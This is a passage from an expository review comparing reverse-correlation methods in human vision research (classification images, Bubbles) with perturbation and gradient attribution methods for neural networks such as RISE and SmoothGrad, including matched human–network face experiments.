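The equation also assumes that the template stays the same whatever the holes expose. To test this on people, Murray and Gold used a task from an earlier study with added noise, *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours* (Gold, Murray and colleagues, 2000). Four discs, each with a wedge cut out, mark the corners of a square. When the wedges face inwards, people see a complete square whose edges seem to run across the empty background between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes this illusory square look fat or thin, and the observer says which it is. In the fragmented version, all four wedges face the same way, so no square appears, and the observer must judge from the angles of the discs alone.

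Gold and colleagues had three observers complete 10,000 trials of each version. With the illusory square, one observer used both vertical sides and the other two used mainly the left one. In each case the classification image continued through the empty gap between the discs, where the ideal template is blank. It looked almost the same when the researchers drew real lines in the gap. With the fragmented figure, all three observers relied almost entirely on the top left disc. Murray later tested five more people on it, and each also used a single disc.

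For the bubbles version, Murray and Gold recruited three students who did not know the purpose of the experiment. Each did two or three one-hour sessions. A figure appeared for a fifth of a second through about 30 small holes, and the computer varied the number of holes to keep accuracy near 71%. With the fragmented figure, all three bubbles images peaked at two or three discs. With the illusory square, one student used only a single disc, while everyone in the noise experiments had used at least the pair of discs that make up one side. The gaps between the discs were blank in every map because a hole there shows only plain background, which can neither help nor hurt accuracy. The maps therefore give no sign that people use the illusory edges.

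The equation explains the blank gaps but not the extra discs. Murray and Gold applied it to the earlier classification images to predict what the bubbles images would look like if people had kept their usual strategy. The predicted map for the fragmented figure had only the top left disc. Since the actual map had more, the students must have used a different strategy.

The discs in the bubbles version were also larger, white instead of black, and turned by 10 degrees instead of 1.75. Murray had already obtained the single-disc result with white discs of the larger size turned by up to 8 degrees, so the discs' appearance probably doesn't explain the different result. The students were also different people from the original three observers, and three is a small group. But all eight people tested with noise used one disc, and all three tested with holes used more than one. Random assignment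 of these eleven people to the two groups would produce this split 1 time in 165.

### Using whatever is left

The likely explanation is redundancy. Every disc in the fragmented figure turns by the same amount, so any one of them is enough to answer correctly. A person who sees the whole figure can rely on one disc, but when a mask hides that disc, it makes sense to use another. A linear observer can't switch because its weights are fixed, so a disc with zero weight doesn't help it even when no other disc is visible.

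Suppose, for example, that a figure contains two discs. Either one is enough to answer correctly, and each is visible on a random half of the trials. A person looks at the left disc whenever it is visible, uses the right one if it isn't, and guesses if both are hidden. This person is correct on every trial that shows either disc, and on 87.5% of trials overall. The bubbles image therefore gives both discs a value of 1, compared with 0.875 for a patch of background. The discs look equally important, although this person would never use the right one if the whole figure were visible.

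Murray and Gold cite earlier signs of the same flexibility. Schwartz, Bayer and Pelli had found that people used different parts of a face depending on which parts the experimenters covered with noise. Similarly, people can read a letter shown in any one narrow band of spatial frequencies, but they rely on a single narrow band when they see the intact letter. This is a reason for caution about the face maps too, because Bonnar and colleagues punched separate holes in each frequency band.

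Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated the problem in 2001 and run a control experiment. They compared how well people identified whole faces, faces reduced to the regions that Bubbles had marked as helpful, and faces reduced to the remaining regions. People did about equally well with whole faces and with the helpful regions, and much worse with the rest. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that the helpful regions were the ones people used to identify whole faces.

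The control does show that those regions are enough to identify a face and that the others are much less useful, but it doesn't show that people use all the useful ones when they see the whole face. In the two-disc case, a person would also do equally well with the whole figure and with only the discs, even though they normally ignore the right disc. Contrast was also a problem, because Gosselin and Schyns had given all three kinds of picture the same total contrast energy, which concentrated the contrast of the reduced faces in the helpful regions. Murray and Gold argue that at equal local contrast, people might have done worse with the reduced faces than with whole ones.

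### The reply

Gosselin and Schyns answered in *No troubles with bubbles*, and Murray and Gold (2004) took up its main arguments in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. One argument was that the linear observer is too simple to matter. Gosselin and Schyns study how people categorise faces, objects and scenes, and they considered a model of weighted pixels "not sufficiently general in scope" to dictate how to study this. Murray and Gold responded that many nonlinear observers are approximately linear over a narrow range of pictures, and that nobody had offered a rigorous analysis of Bubbles for any other kind of observer.

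Both points are fair, but the approximation suits faint noise better than it suits holes. Hiding most of a face is a large change, and the fragmented figures show that people depart from a fixed template in that situation. The equation is therefore a weak guide to what a bubbles image of a person contains. It gives a better reason not to assume that the image reveals everything a person uses, because the image doesn't do so even for the simplest observer.

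Gosselin and Schyns accepted the equation but argued that the template can still be recovered in every interesting case. An experimenter could use single-pixel holes to avoid the blur, then divide the map by the ideal template. In the three-pixel example, dividing $(2, 0, 0)$ by $(1, 0, 1)$ gives 2 for the first pixel and 0 for the third, both correct. The second is zero divided by zero, so its weight remains unknown.

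Murray and Gold replied that such pixels are common and often the interesting ones. People use the unmoving line in vernier tasks and the empty gaps in illusory squares, and when detecting a brief signal, they are influenced by the moments before and after it. Pixels where the ideal template is close to zero also cause problems. If the second value were 0.01 instead of 0, dividing by it would turn an error of 0.05 in the map into an error of 5, far larger than the true weight of 1. Murray and Gold clearly have the better argument on this point.

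The dispute over strategies is less one-sided. Gosselin and Schyns ran a new experiment in which people identified faces through holes and in added noise, and concluded that people used roughly the same strategy in both conditions. They also argued that seeing through gaps is natural, since everyday objects often hide parts of one another. Murray and Gold objected to how Gosselin and Schyns had computed the classification image, because each response covered several different faces and the noise for each face needed separate treatment. They also doubted that everyday occlusion is a good comparison, since a nearer object usually hides one large connected part, and people rarely have to identify a face through 25 small holes scattered at random.

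In another new experiment, Gosselin and Schyns found that the contrast energy people needed to identify a face fell linearly as the number of holes rose, and took this as a sign of a constant strategy. Murray and Gold had used a similar argument to defend added noise. The energy people need rises linearly with the strength of the noise, in the fat and thin task as in almost every other, and a proof links this relationship to an observer who samples the picture with constant efficiency. No such proof existed for holes, so Murray and Gold found Gosselin and Schyns's interpretation plausible but unproven.

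This experiment also used 400 to 700 tiny holes, compared with about 25 larger ones in earlier Bubbles studies. With so many holes, some of every region is visible on every trial, and people have little reason to switch from one feature to another. The result therefore supports a less disruptive version of Bubbles more strongly than it supports the maps researchers had already published. Murray and Gold had proposed a similar version, in which the experimenter multiplies each pixel's contrast by a random number close to 1, typically between 0.9 and 1.1. The whole picture stays visible, and for a linear observer the map contains the same information as an ordinary bubbles image.

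Murray and Gold's experiment proves that holes can change what information people use. According to Murray and Gold, Gosselin and Schyns did not discuss that result when they defended the method against this charge. But the experiment covers only one task, which Murray and Gold chose because earlier work had discussed it, not to make the disruption as large as possible. It doesn't show that the maps for faces are wrong. Faces also have redundant features, though these are not copies of each other as the discs are, and how much people switch between them has to be measured.

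### Good with whole faces, good with fragments

*When less is more* (Royer, Blais and colleagues, 2015) found that people who were better at recognising whole faces needed far fewer holes to recognise a face, with a correlation of −0.79. The correlation was still −0.72 after the researchers controlled for general visual and cognitive ability, so general ability alone does not explain it. This is evidence against a concern about showing faces in fragments. Many psychologists believe that people perceive a face as an indivisible whole, in which case fragments should force them to recognise it in an unusual way, and skill with whole faces should be a poor guide to performance with fragments.

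That study had only 35 participants, all French Canadian. *An online replication of the association between face perception abilities* (Côté, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 115 more varied participants, who matched a complete face to one of two partly hidden ones. The correlations were −0.52 when the complete face appeared from the side and −0.48 from the front. *Efficient Eyes* (Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 people and found correlations of −0.58 for matching identity but only −0.26 for judging gender. Both papers found the link again, but it was weaker. A correlation of −0.79 means that ability with whole faces accounts for about 62% of the variation in the number of holes people need, and one of −0.5 means about 25%.

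Royer and colleagues infer that hiding much of a face has little effect on how people process it. The correlations suggest that Bubbles measures a skill related to ordinary face recognition. They are weaker evidence about the maps, because a person can be good at both tasks while using different features in each. In the fat and thin task, for example, someone with sharp eyesight would presumably do well with the whole figure and also need few holes, despite using one disc in the first case and three in the second.

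A more direct test is to relate a person's map to how well that person does with whole faces. The 2026 study by Côté and colleagues did this for the eyes. People who were better with whole faces relied more on the eye region when they saw faces through holes, with correlations of 0.27 for identity and 0.25 for gender. This is some evidence that the maps capture a feature that matters in whole faces, but reliance on the eyes accounts for only about 7% of the differences between people.

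Practice can also change a map. In *How does face recognition improve?*, Lamontagne, Ledrou-Paquet and colleagues (2026) had four people each complete 12,000 trials with the same ten faces over 8 to 11 sessions. The participants also studied the faces every day between sessions. The eyes were the most useful region throughout, but accuracy depended on them more in the last session than in the first, especially for fine detail. Lamontagne and colleagues take this to mean that people get better at using the eyes as a face becomes familiar. Practice at recognising faces through holes could produce the same change. Separating these explanations would require a second group who learned the faces equally well but saw them whole until the final session.

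## Attribution methods that run the same experiment on a model

A neural network can take the student's place in a Bubbles experiment because the student only responds to partly hidden pictures. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) builds a saliency method on this procedure, although it does not cite Gosselin and Schyns. The method, randomized input sampling for explanation (RISE), needs only a network's input pictures and output scores, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, but one of them has the same expected result as an experiment with added noise.

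### Random masks

For each trial, the computer switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, smoothing the borders between cells, and shifts it by a random amount. It multiplies the photograph by the resulting mask, which keeps some regions and blacks out others, and records the network's score for one category. Petsiuk and colleagues used coarse cells because they leave far fewer possible masks to sample, and because small changes to scattered pixels can change a network's score a lot.

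The importance of pixel $i$ is the average score over all masks that leave it visible:

$$S(i) = E\big[f(I \circ M)\;\big|\;M_i = 1\big] \approx \frac{\sum_k f(I \circ M_k)\,M_{k,i}}{K\,E[M_i]}$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $M$ is a mask, $f$ is the score and $K$ is the number of masks. If $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the RISE formula is the same as the formula for a bubbles image, except that RISE divides by the expected sum of the masks instead of the actual sum.

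RISE maps can also help explain a model's mistakes. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" peaked on the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

A bubbles image pools many pictures and counts correct answers, while a RISE map describes one picture and one category's score, so the two can highlight different pixels. For the linear observer with the template $(2, 1, 0)$ and the pictures $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, the second pixel is blank in the bubbles image, as in the earlier example, because it is the same in both pictures. RISE, run on the first picture with each pixel kept half of the time, gives $(2.5, 2, 1.5)$. The irrelevant third pixel gets 1.5, the average score over all masks. The second pixel gets more than that because exposing it raises the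 score. In this respect RISE resembles a gradient map more than a bubbles image.

A network normally has no internal noise. It gives the same masked picture the same score every time, so all the uncertainty in the map comes from the choice of masks. Researchers can also run many more trials on a network than on a person. Bonnar and colleagues used 500 trials from each student, spread over twenty photographs, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per photograph for ResNet50 and 4,000 for an older network, VGG16.

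Even 32,768 masks are often too few for RISE to produce a repeatable map. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, with a new set of 32,768 masks each time. The three maps agreed for only 389 of the photographs. The cut-off for agreement was partly a matter of judgment, but a RISE map clearly needs the same test of repeatability as a person's classification image. Repeatability also depends on the mask settings. For one photograph of goldfish, the maps agreed when the masks kept a tenth of the cells visible, but not when they kept half.

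### From added noise to gradients

To make a classification image of a network, an experimenter can add Gaussian white noise $N$ to an image $x$, multiply each noise field by the score it produced, and average the products. The score replaces the key press. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ at every pixel, then:

$$E[f(x+N)\,N] = \sigma^2\,E[\nabla f(x+N)]$$

The classification image equals the network's gradient, averaged over noisy copies of the image and multiplied by a constant.

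The proof for one pixel takes two steps. The Gaussian density $\varphi$ has the derivative $\varphi'(n) = -\,n\,\varphi(n)/\sigma^2$, so $n\,\varphi(n)$ can be replaced with $-\sigma^2\varphi'(n)$. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the density to the score:

$$\int f(x+n)\,n\,\varphi(n)\,dn = -\sigma^2\!\int f(x+n)\,\varphi'(n)\,dn = \sigma^2\!\int f'(x+n)\,\varphi(n)\,dn$$

The boundary term vanishes because the density falls to zero quickly. In white noise the pixels are independent, so the same argument works for each pixel. Statisticians call this result Stein's lemma.

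A yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient, because it jumps from one value to the other. But the probability of a "yes" changes smoothly with the image, and an ordinary classification image is proportional to the gradient of that probability. For the three-pixel observer without internal noise, this reproduces the earlier result of $(1.43, 0.71, 0)$.

In machine learning, the averaged gradient is called SmoothGrad. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it to clean up gradient maps, which tend to look speckled. They suspected that the speckle arises because the derivative fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. When they changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly, so they averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave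 the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference. They chose these settings by eye because they had no ground truth for the maps.

LIME fits a simple formula to a model's scores for altered copies of an input. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used Stein's lemma to show that a version of LIME has the same expected map as SmoothGrad when both use Gaussian noise and LIME's formula is linear. The result also covers correlated noise, with the same covariance correction that psychophysicists use. For a nonlinear network, this correction recovers the average gradient under the noise used, and that average can change with the noise.

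A SmoothGrad map is therefore a classification image of a network around one photograph, and what it measures depends partly on the noise level. The match holds only for signed values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps of photographs, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. Anyone comparing an absolute-value map with a person's classification image would have to restore the map's signs or remove the signs from both.

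Using the gradient takes much less computation. Suppose the score is a weighted sum that gives equal weight to all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. One backward pass recovers every weight exactly. Averaging noise multiplied by scores takes about 50,000 noisy copies before a pixel's expected value equals its standard error, even if the experimenter first subtracts the mean score. With yes-or-no answers it would take about 79,000, so a precise score replaces only about one and a half yes-or-no answers in this example. Agarwal and colleagues proved bounds with a similar gap. The number of copies that guarantees an accurate map grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs if the method uses gradients, but slightly faster than linearly if it uses only scores. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds, and SmoothGrad still settled sooner.

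*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) ranks methods that alter the input above pure gradients for faithfulness, because those methods measure how the model behaves when evidence is removed or kept. This is a fair criticism of the gradient at a single point, but it applies less to SmoothGrad, because an experimenter could obtain its expected map by altering the input and recording only the model's scores.

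Other saliency methods are less closely related to reverse correlation, and not all of them are forms of it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear formula to the model near one input. They differ in how they vary the input (for example with Gaussian noise or random masks) and in how they measure the error of the fit. The eight include SmoothGrad, LIME and the plain gradient, but not Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's internal feature maps. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, grouped 26 methods, including RISE, that simulate removing features, but many of them do not average over random trials.

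### Two correct maps that disagree

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small example in which a network's output levels off. Suppose the score is $f = \min(1,\,x_1 + x_2)$ and both pixels have the value 1. Either pixel alone brings the score to its maximum. We can add a third pixel, also with the value 1, that the network ignores.

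The gradient is zero at all three pixels, because the sum is 2 and a tiny change leaves the score at 1. Hiding any one pixel also leaves the score at 1. For RISE, suppose each pixel stays visible with probability 1/2 and hidden pixels become 0. The score is 1 whenever the first or second pixel is visible. When the third is visible, the score is 1 unless the other two are both hidden, which happens a quarter of the time. So the RISE map is $(1, 1, 0.75)$.

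SmoothGrad falls in between. Its value at each of the first two pixels is the probability that noise pushes their sum below 1, where the score starts to change with the sum.

| Map | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to the pixel | (0, 0, 0) |
| Hiding one pixel at a time | Drop in score | (0, 0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | Average effect of a tiny change, over noisy copies | (0.0002, 0.0002, 0) |
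| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | The same, with stronger noise | (0.24, 0.24, 0) |
| RISE | Average score when the pixel is visible | (1, 1, 0.75) |
| RISE minus the average score when the pixel is hidden | Average effect of revealing the pixel | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

All of these maps are correct. The gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. RISE measures the average score when a pixel is visible and random parts of the rest of the image are hidden. It would be a mistake to conclude from the gradient that the network ignores the first two pixels, or from RISE that it needs both of them.

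An irrelevant pixel gets 0.75 because that is the average score over all masks. Subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden brings its value to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues instead deal with the flat region by comparing the picture with a blank reference and dividing the difference in score among the pixels. The first two pixels are both 0 in the reference, and this method also gives them 0.5 each.

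RISE has the same ambiguity as the two-disc example, in which random holes made both discs look equally important. The gradient, by contrast, assigns no importance to evidence that has a backup. Such evidence is common in photographs, where a network might recognise a dog from either its ears or its snout. Han and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. If a linear formula cannot capture the model everywhere, any explanation that fits well under one kind of variation fits badly under some other. A saliency map should therefore come with a description of how its method varied the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

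### A million noise images

RISE and SmoothGrad both start from a photograph. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) used noise alone, much as Rieth and colleagues did with people. They trained a small convolutional network, then the standard type for images, to read handwritten digits from the public MNIST collection with 99.2% accuracy. They then showed it a million images of white noise and averaged the ones that received each label.

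For the digits 0 to 7, the average noise looked recognisably like the digit, and rough shapes were already visible after 10,000 images. The network labelled most of the noise "8", perhaps because an 8 shares so much structure with other digits. When Borji and Lin fed it the average noise for "8", the network classified it as "2". A label given to nearly all the noise produces a poor map because its average is close to the average of all the noise, which is featureless.

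Borji and Lin also tested logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per digit. Its maps did not look like digits, unlike the network's, and Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may share mechanisms with human vision. They also used each set of maps as a crude classifier, assigning every test digit to the map it matched best. The logistic regression maps got 47.6% right, compared with 25.8% for the network's maps and 10% for guessing. The maps that looked less like digits held more usable information, so appearance seems to be a poor guide to how much a map holds.

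A test with a planted shortcut is stronger evidence for the method. Borji and Lin took half the zeros in the training set, put a small cross in the top left corner of each and relabelled them as ones. A network trained on this set classified ordinary digits well but classified every zero with a cross as a one. Its classification images had a strong spot where the cross had been. The average gradient over training pictures showed a planted patch more faintly. Borji and Lin also used the method to locate a different mark on eights, and a mark on photographs of birds relabelled as cats.

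Real photographs lack this kind of answer key. Using white noise also avoids the problem that Clark and colleagues found with watermarks, which attribution methods highlighted whether or not the network had learned to use them. White noise contains no watermark and no edges that differ systematically from place to place, so a spot too strong to be chance must come from the network.

The approach failed at a realistic scale. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the maps from the best network, ResNet152, classified 0.18% of 50,000 test photographs correctly (about 90), compared with 0.1% (about 50) for guessing. The maps therefore contained some information, but not enough to be useful. ResNet152 assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the categories, and SqueezeNet assigned all of them to a single category. Borji and Lin used random mixtures of striped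 patches here instead of white noise, and to save computing time they made them 32 by 32 pixels for networks trained on 224 by 224. Full-size noise might do better, but a single average map is a bad fit for a category whose objects appear in any position and pose. Even on a collection of small photographs in only ten categories, the maps did not resemble the objects.

Researchers have since used noise around actual training examples, and have tried both added noise and Bubbles-style masks on three kinds of classifier. These were a convolutional network for handwritten digits, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between categories) trained to tell speech from music, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) trained to identify sleep stages from recordings of the nervous system. The forest is a useful case because its output changes in steps, so its gradient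 is zero almost everywhere, but noise can still carry an input across a step. The maps were easy to interpret for all three. The researchers compared them quantitatively with established methods only for the convolutional network, where the maps matched those methods. For the other two, the evidence is that the maps made sense to people, which is a measure of plausibility.

### Checking a map without people

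An examiner can use these experiments to check a heatmap without asking anyone which parts of the picture are important. The examiner applies random masks or noise to the same photograph, runs the altered copies through the same network, and compares the regions that raised the score with the ones the heatmap marks. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Petsiuk and colleagues argue that human judgement should be kept out of the evaluation. If a network recognises a car partly by the road, comparing the heatmap with a box drawn around the car would penalise an accurate map for marking the road.

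The check can be exact for SmoothGrad. With the same network, photograph and noise level, a map computed from the network's scores alone must match the SmoothGrad map up to sampling error, so a larger discrepancy means there is an error in the calculation. Grad-CAM has no such identity. If its heatmap disagrees with RISE, the heatmap may be inaccurate, or the two methods may measure different things, as in the example with the flat region.

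In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used RISE as an independent reference for four networks that sort semiconductor wafers by defect pattern. They paired each network with a heatmap method suited to its design, and scored every map by blacking out pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's confidence. Lower scores are better. The usual heatmaps scored between 0.21 and 0.53, while RISE scored about 0.1 for all four networks. The large differences between the usual heatmaps therefore came mostly from the heatmap methods rather than the networks.

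RISE had an advantage because it hides regions in much the same way as the test does. The choice of test mattered for the other maps too. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blacking them out, the ranking of the networks reversed. Even a test that doesn't involve people requires a decision about what counts as removing part of a picture.

### Pictures unlike any in training

The choice of values for hidden pixels matters because a network receives a number for every pixel, hidden or not. A person looking through holes in a grey mask knows that the mask is not part of the face, but the network's training data may not have included anything like a half-masked photograph.

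Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out square patches of photographs. ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the model's predictions had little to do with the original object, even when the researchers had removed the least relevant patches first. The pattern of black squares was itself influencing the predictions. The researchers also made LIME maps with eight different fill colours, and for ResNet50 these agreed with one another hardly more than random maps would.

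Those tests did not include RISE, whose masks have softer edges. But Brunke and colleagues found that RISE maps also depend on what fills the hidden areas, even when they considered only maps that came out the same in repeated runs. In one photograph of a bird, the left wing stood out with one fill and the feet stood out with another. Using more masks would not show which map is right, because each map is already stable for its own fill.

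The consequences could be serious in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. A method that hides regions and measures the change in score would mark those irrelevant parts as evidence for the tumour. For tissue slides, Innani and colleagues note that random masks may not match realistic regions of tissue, and that mask size limits the detail the map can resolve.

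Vision transformers allow a better kind of removal. They process a picture as a set of patches, so an experimenter can leave some out without putting anything in their place. Jain and colleagues found that such a network usually kept its original answer, or gave a related one, when large parts of the picture were missing. Convolutional networks need a complete image, so removed patches must be replaced with something, but training the networks on pictures with half of the patches blacked out reduced the problems this causes.

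Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that requires less computation because it adjusts only the network's final scores. They fit a linear correction so that the scores for a masked picture match those for the intact one, and this improved LIME maps of brain scans. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modifies RISE itself, so that each mask's weight also depends on how typical the masked picture looks.

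These remedies have drawbacks. After retraining or correction, the map describes the altered model, and a hospital that runs the original needs evidence that both models rely on the same features. Weighting masks by how typical the masked pictures look leaves the model unchanged, but it favours some combinations of visible regions over others. A region can then appear important because it is often visible alongside regions that affect the model's output, much as a pixel can in correlated noise.

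Added noise raises the same difficulty, and the experimenter can control it only by choosing the noise's strength. Faint noise keeps the picture close to the photographs the network was trained on. In the flat-region example, though, noise at the top of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend gave the two relevant pixels a value of only 0.0002. Noise five times as strong raised that value to 0.24, but a photograph with that much noise would be barely recognisable, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles a clean one.

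## Giving people and networks the same reverse-correlation experiment

A person's map and a network's map can differ because the two observers use different visual information, or because the experimenters used different methods to make the maps. Even the same person produces different maps with the classification-image and bubbles methods. The matched design removes the difference in method by giving both observers the same base image, the same kind of random noise and the same question, and by computing both maps with the same formula.

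Unlike a network, a person gets tired and may answer differently when shown the same image again. This inconsistency, called internal noise, makes the human map fainter. Correlation suits the comparison because it is unaffected by faintness. But internal noise also makes the map less precise, which lowers the correlation.

### How high the correlation could go

Suppose each pixel of a human map is the sum of a true value and an independent chance error. The map's reliability, $\rho$, is the share of its variance that comes from the true values. Nobody can observe those, but an experimenter can divide the trials at random into two halves, compute a map from each and correlate the two. This split-half correlation, $r_{\text{half}}$, understates the reliability of the full map, because each half has twice the error variance. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for that:

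$$\rho = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

A model map that matched the true human values perfectly would correlate with the measured human map at only $\sqrt{\rho_H}$, which is the noise ceiling. If the model's map also contains sampling error and has reliability $\rho_M$, the limit falls to $\sqrt{\rho_H\,\rho_M}$. Dividing the observed correlation by this limit estimates what it would be without any error:

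$$r_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_H\,\rho_M}}$$

If half of the earlier observer's 4,096 equally large pixel weights are positive and half are negative, the expected split-half correlation after 1,000 trials is 0.07. The reliability of the full map is then about 0.13, and the noise ceiling is 0.37. A network with the same template would get an agreement score of 0.37, which looks like a poor match. After 16,000 trials, the ceiling would be 0.84.

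The correction becomes erratic when the data are poor. In the same example, chance could easily move the split-half correlation to 0.04 or 0.10, which would make the corrected score for two identical templates 1.32 or 0.86. Averaging over many random splits removes the chance effect of using one particular split, but it can't make up for too few trials.

The experimenter also has to choose between splitting each person's trials, which shows how precise the map is for the people tested, and splitting the people, which shows how well it would hold for others. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling for a model that must make the same prediction for everybody. For the upper bound, they average all participants' answers and measure how well the average predicts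 each participant. For the lower bound, they leave that participant out of the average.

In Ueda (2025), *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, participants memorised a face and then repeatedly chose which of two noisy faces looked more like it. A face-recognition network measured how closely each participant's classification image resembled the memorised face. The similarity score stopped changing after about 200 trials, but the network could not always identify which face a group had memorised, so a stable score is not necessarily a good one.

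### Male or female

*Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2021) reports a matched experiment on judging gender. The researchers started with VGG-Face, a network that others had trained to identify about 2,600 people from more than two million photographs. They replaced its last layer with two units, "male" and "female", and trained only the connections to those units, using 21,458 photographs of 52 people. The network then correctly classified 98.6% of 1,000 photographs of new people.

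The base image was a grey, frontal face halfway between the average man and the average woman in the training photographs. VGG-Face gave it a 54% probability of being female. On each trial, Song and colleagues added a mixture of striped patches at five scales, from 2 to 32 cycles across the image, with 4,092 randomly chosen amplitudes.

Sixteen students in Beijing each classified 1,000 noisy faces, each shown for one second, and VGG-Face classified 20,000. The students' classification image correlated with the network's at 0.73. Song and colleagues compared only the noise, so the base face that both images shared could not raise the correlation.

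They also computed the correlation at each scale, and did the same for AlexNet, an older network:

| Cycles per image | Random amplitudes | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people | Typical size of a chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

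The last column roughly estimates the typical chance value as one divided by the square root of the number of amplitudes. At the coarsest scale, only twelve independent numbers determine all the pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, so the correlation rests on far less data than the pixel count suggests. The value of 0.87 is still about three times the typical chance value, so the match is unlikely to be an accident.

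Song and colleagues conclude that people and VGG-Face share mainly coarse information. That fits earlier work on judging gender from faces, but the correlations at fine scales could also be low because the students' map is mostly chance error there. Only 12 of the 4,092 amplitudes differed significantly between the students' "male" and "female" trials, nine of them at the two coarsest scales, compared with 104 for VGG-Face. If the reliability at the finest scale were 0.05 for the students' map and 0.30 for the network's, the highest possible correlation would be 0.12, and a correlation of 0.11 would mean almost perfect agreement. If both maps were highly reliable, the same correlation would mean that people and the network used different details. The paper's main text gives no split-half reliability or noise ceiling, so the correlations alone don't settle which explanation is right.

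### Two networks trained on objects

AlexNet had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories. After the same retraining of its last layer, it judged gender with 89.3% accuracy, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with the students'. A network can therefore do the task well without producing a human-like map, which makes VGG-Face's correlation of 0.73 more informative.

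To test whether the difference came from the networks' designs, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but was trained on photographs of objects. Its map was also largely unlike the students', which makes training the likelier explanation. They argue more specifically that a network needs practice at telling individuals apart. The controls don't separate that practice from general experience with faces, because VGG-Face was trained on two million pictures of faces, while the other two networks' training pictures included faces only incidentally. Separating the two would require training a network on the same faces for a different task.

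At 8 cycles per image, AlexNet agreed with the students exactly as well as VGG-Face did, and its correlation of 0.25 is more than three times the typical chance value. Song and colleagues' description of AlexNet's information as completely different from people's is therefore too strong.

Song and colleagues also used each classification image as the weights of a very simple gender classifier, which they applied to 26,902 photographs of faces. With the maps from VGG-Face and from people, the average scores for men and women differed by about 1.6 standard deviations. With a scrambled map they differed by 0.30, and with AlexNet's map by 0.35 in the wrong direction. Since AlexNet usually gets gender right, its map can't be a good account of how it judges ordinary photographs. The noisy faces may have been too unlike the images AlexNet was trained on. It was biased towards "male" for these faces,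 so Song and colleagues had to change its criterion, counting a face as male if the "male" unit responded more strongly than it did to the average noisy face. For VGG-Face, the original and changed criteria produced almost identical maps, with a correlation of 0.99.

The main findings held when Song and colleagues retrained the networks on equal numbers of men and women, and on a second collection of faces. But they used only one base face. A deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture, so its classification image might look different around an old face, a turned head or a face with a beard. People may also change strategy from face to face. The experiment therefore shows agreement between people and networks on one average, expressionless face, and even for that face they could produce the same map through different processing.

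### Faces built from shape and texture

Adding noise to pixels is a slow way to explore faces, because the result is nearly always a noisy picture of the same person. A generative face model is a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, so an experimenter can randomise the numbers instead of the pixels. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used a model built from 3D scans of 355 people. The model describes a face's shape by the positions of 4,735 points and stores skin colouring, called texture, separately.

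The fourteen participants worked at the same institute in Glasgow and knew the four colleagues whose faces served as targets. On each trial, a participant saw six random faces, picked the one most like a given colleague and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant did 1,800 trials per colleague, or 7,200 in all. The participants worked from memory, so their answers could show how each of them remembered the colleagues' faces.

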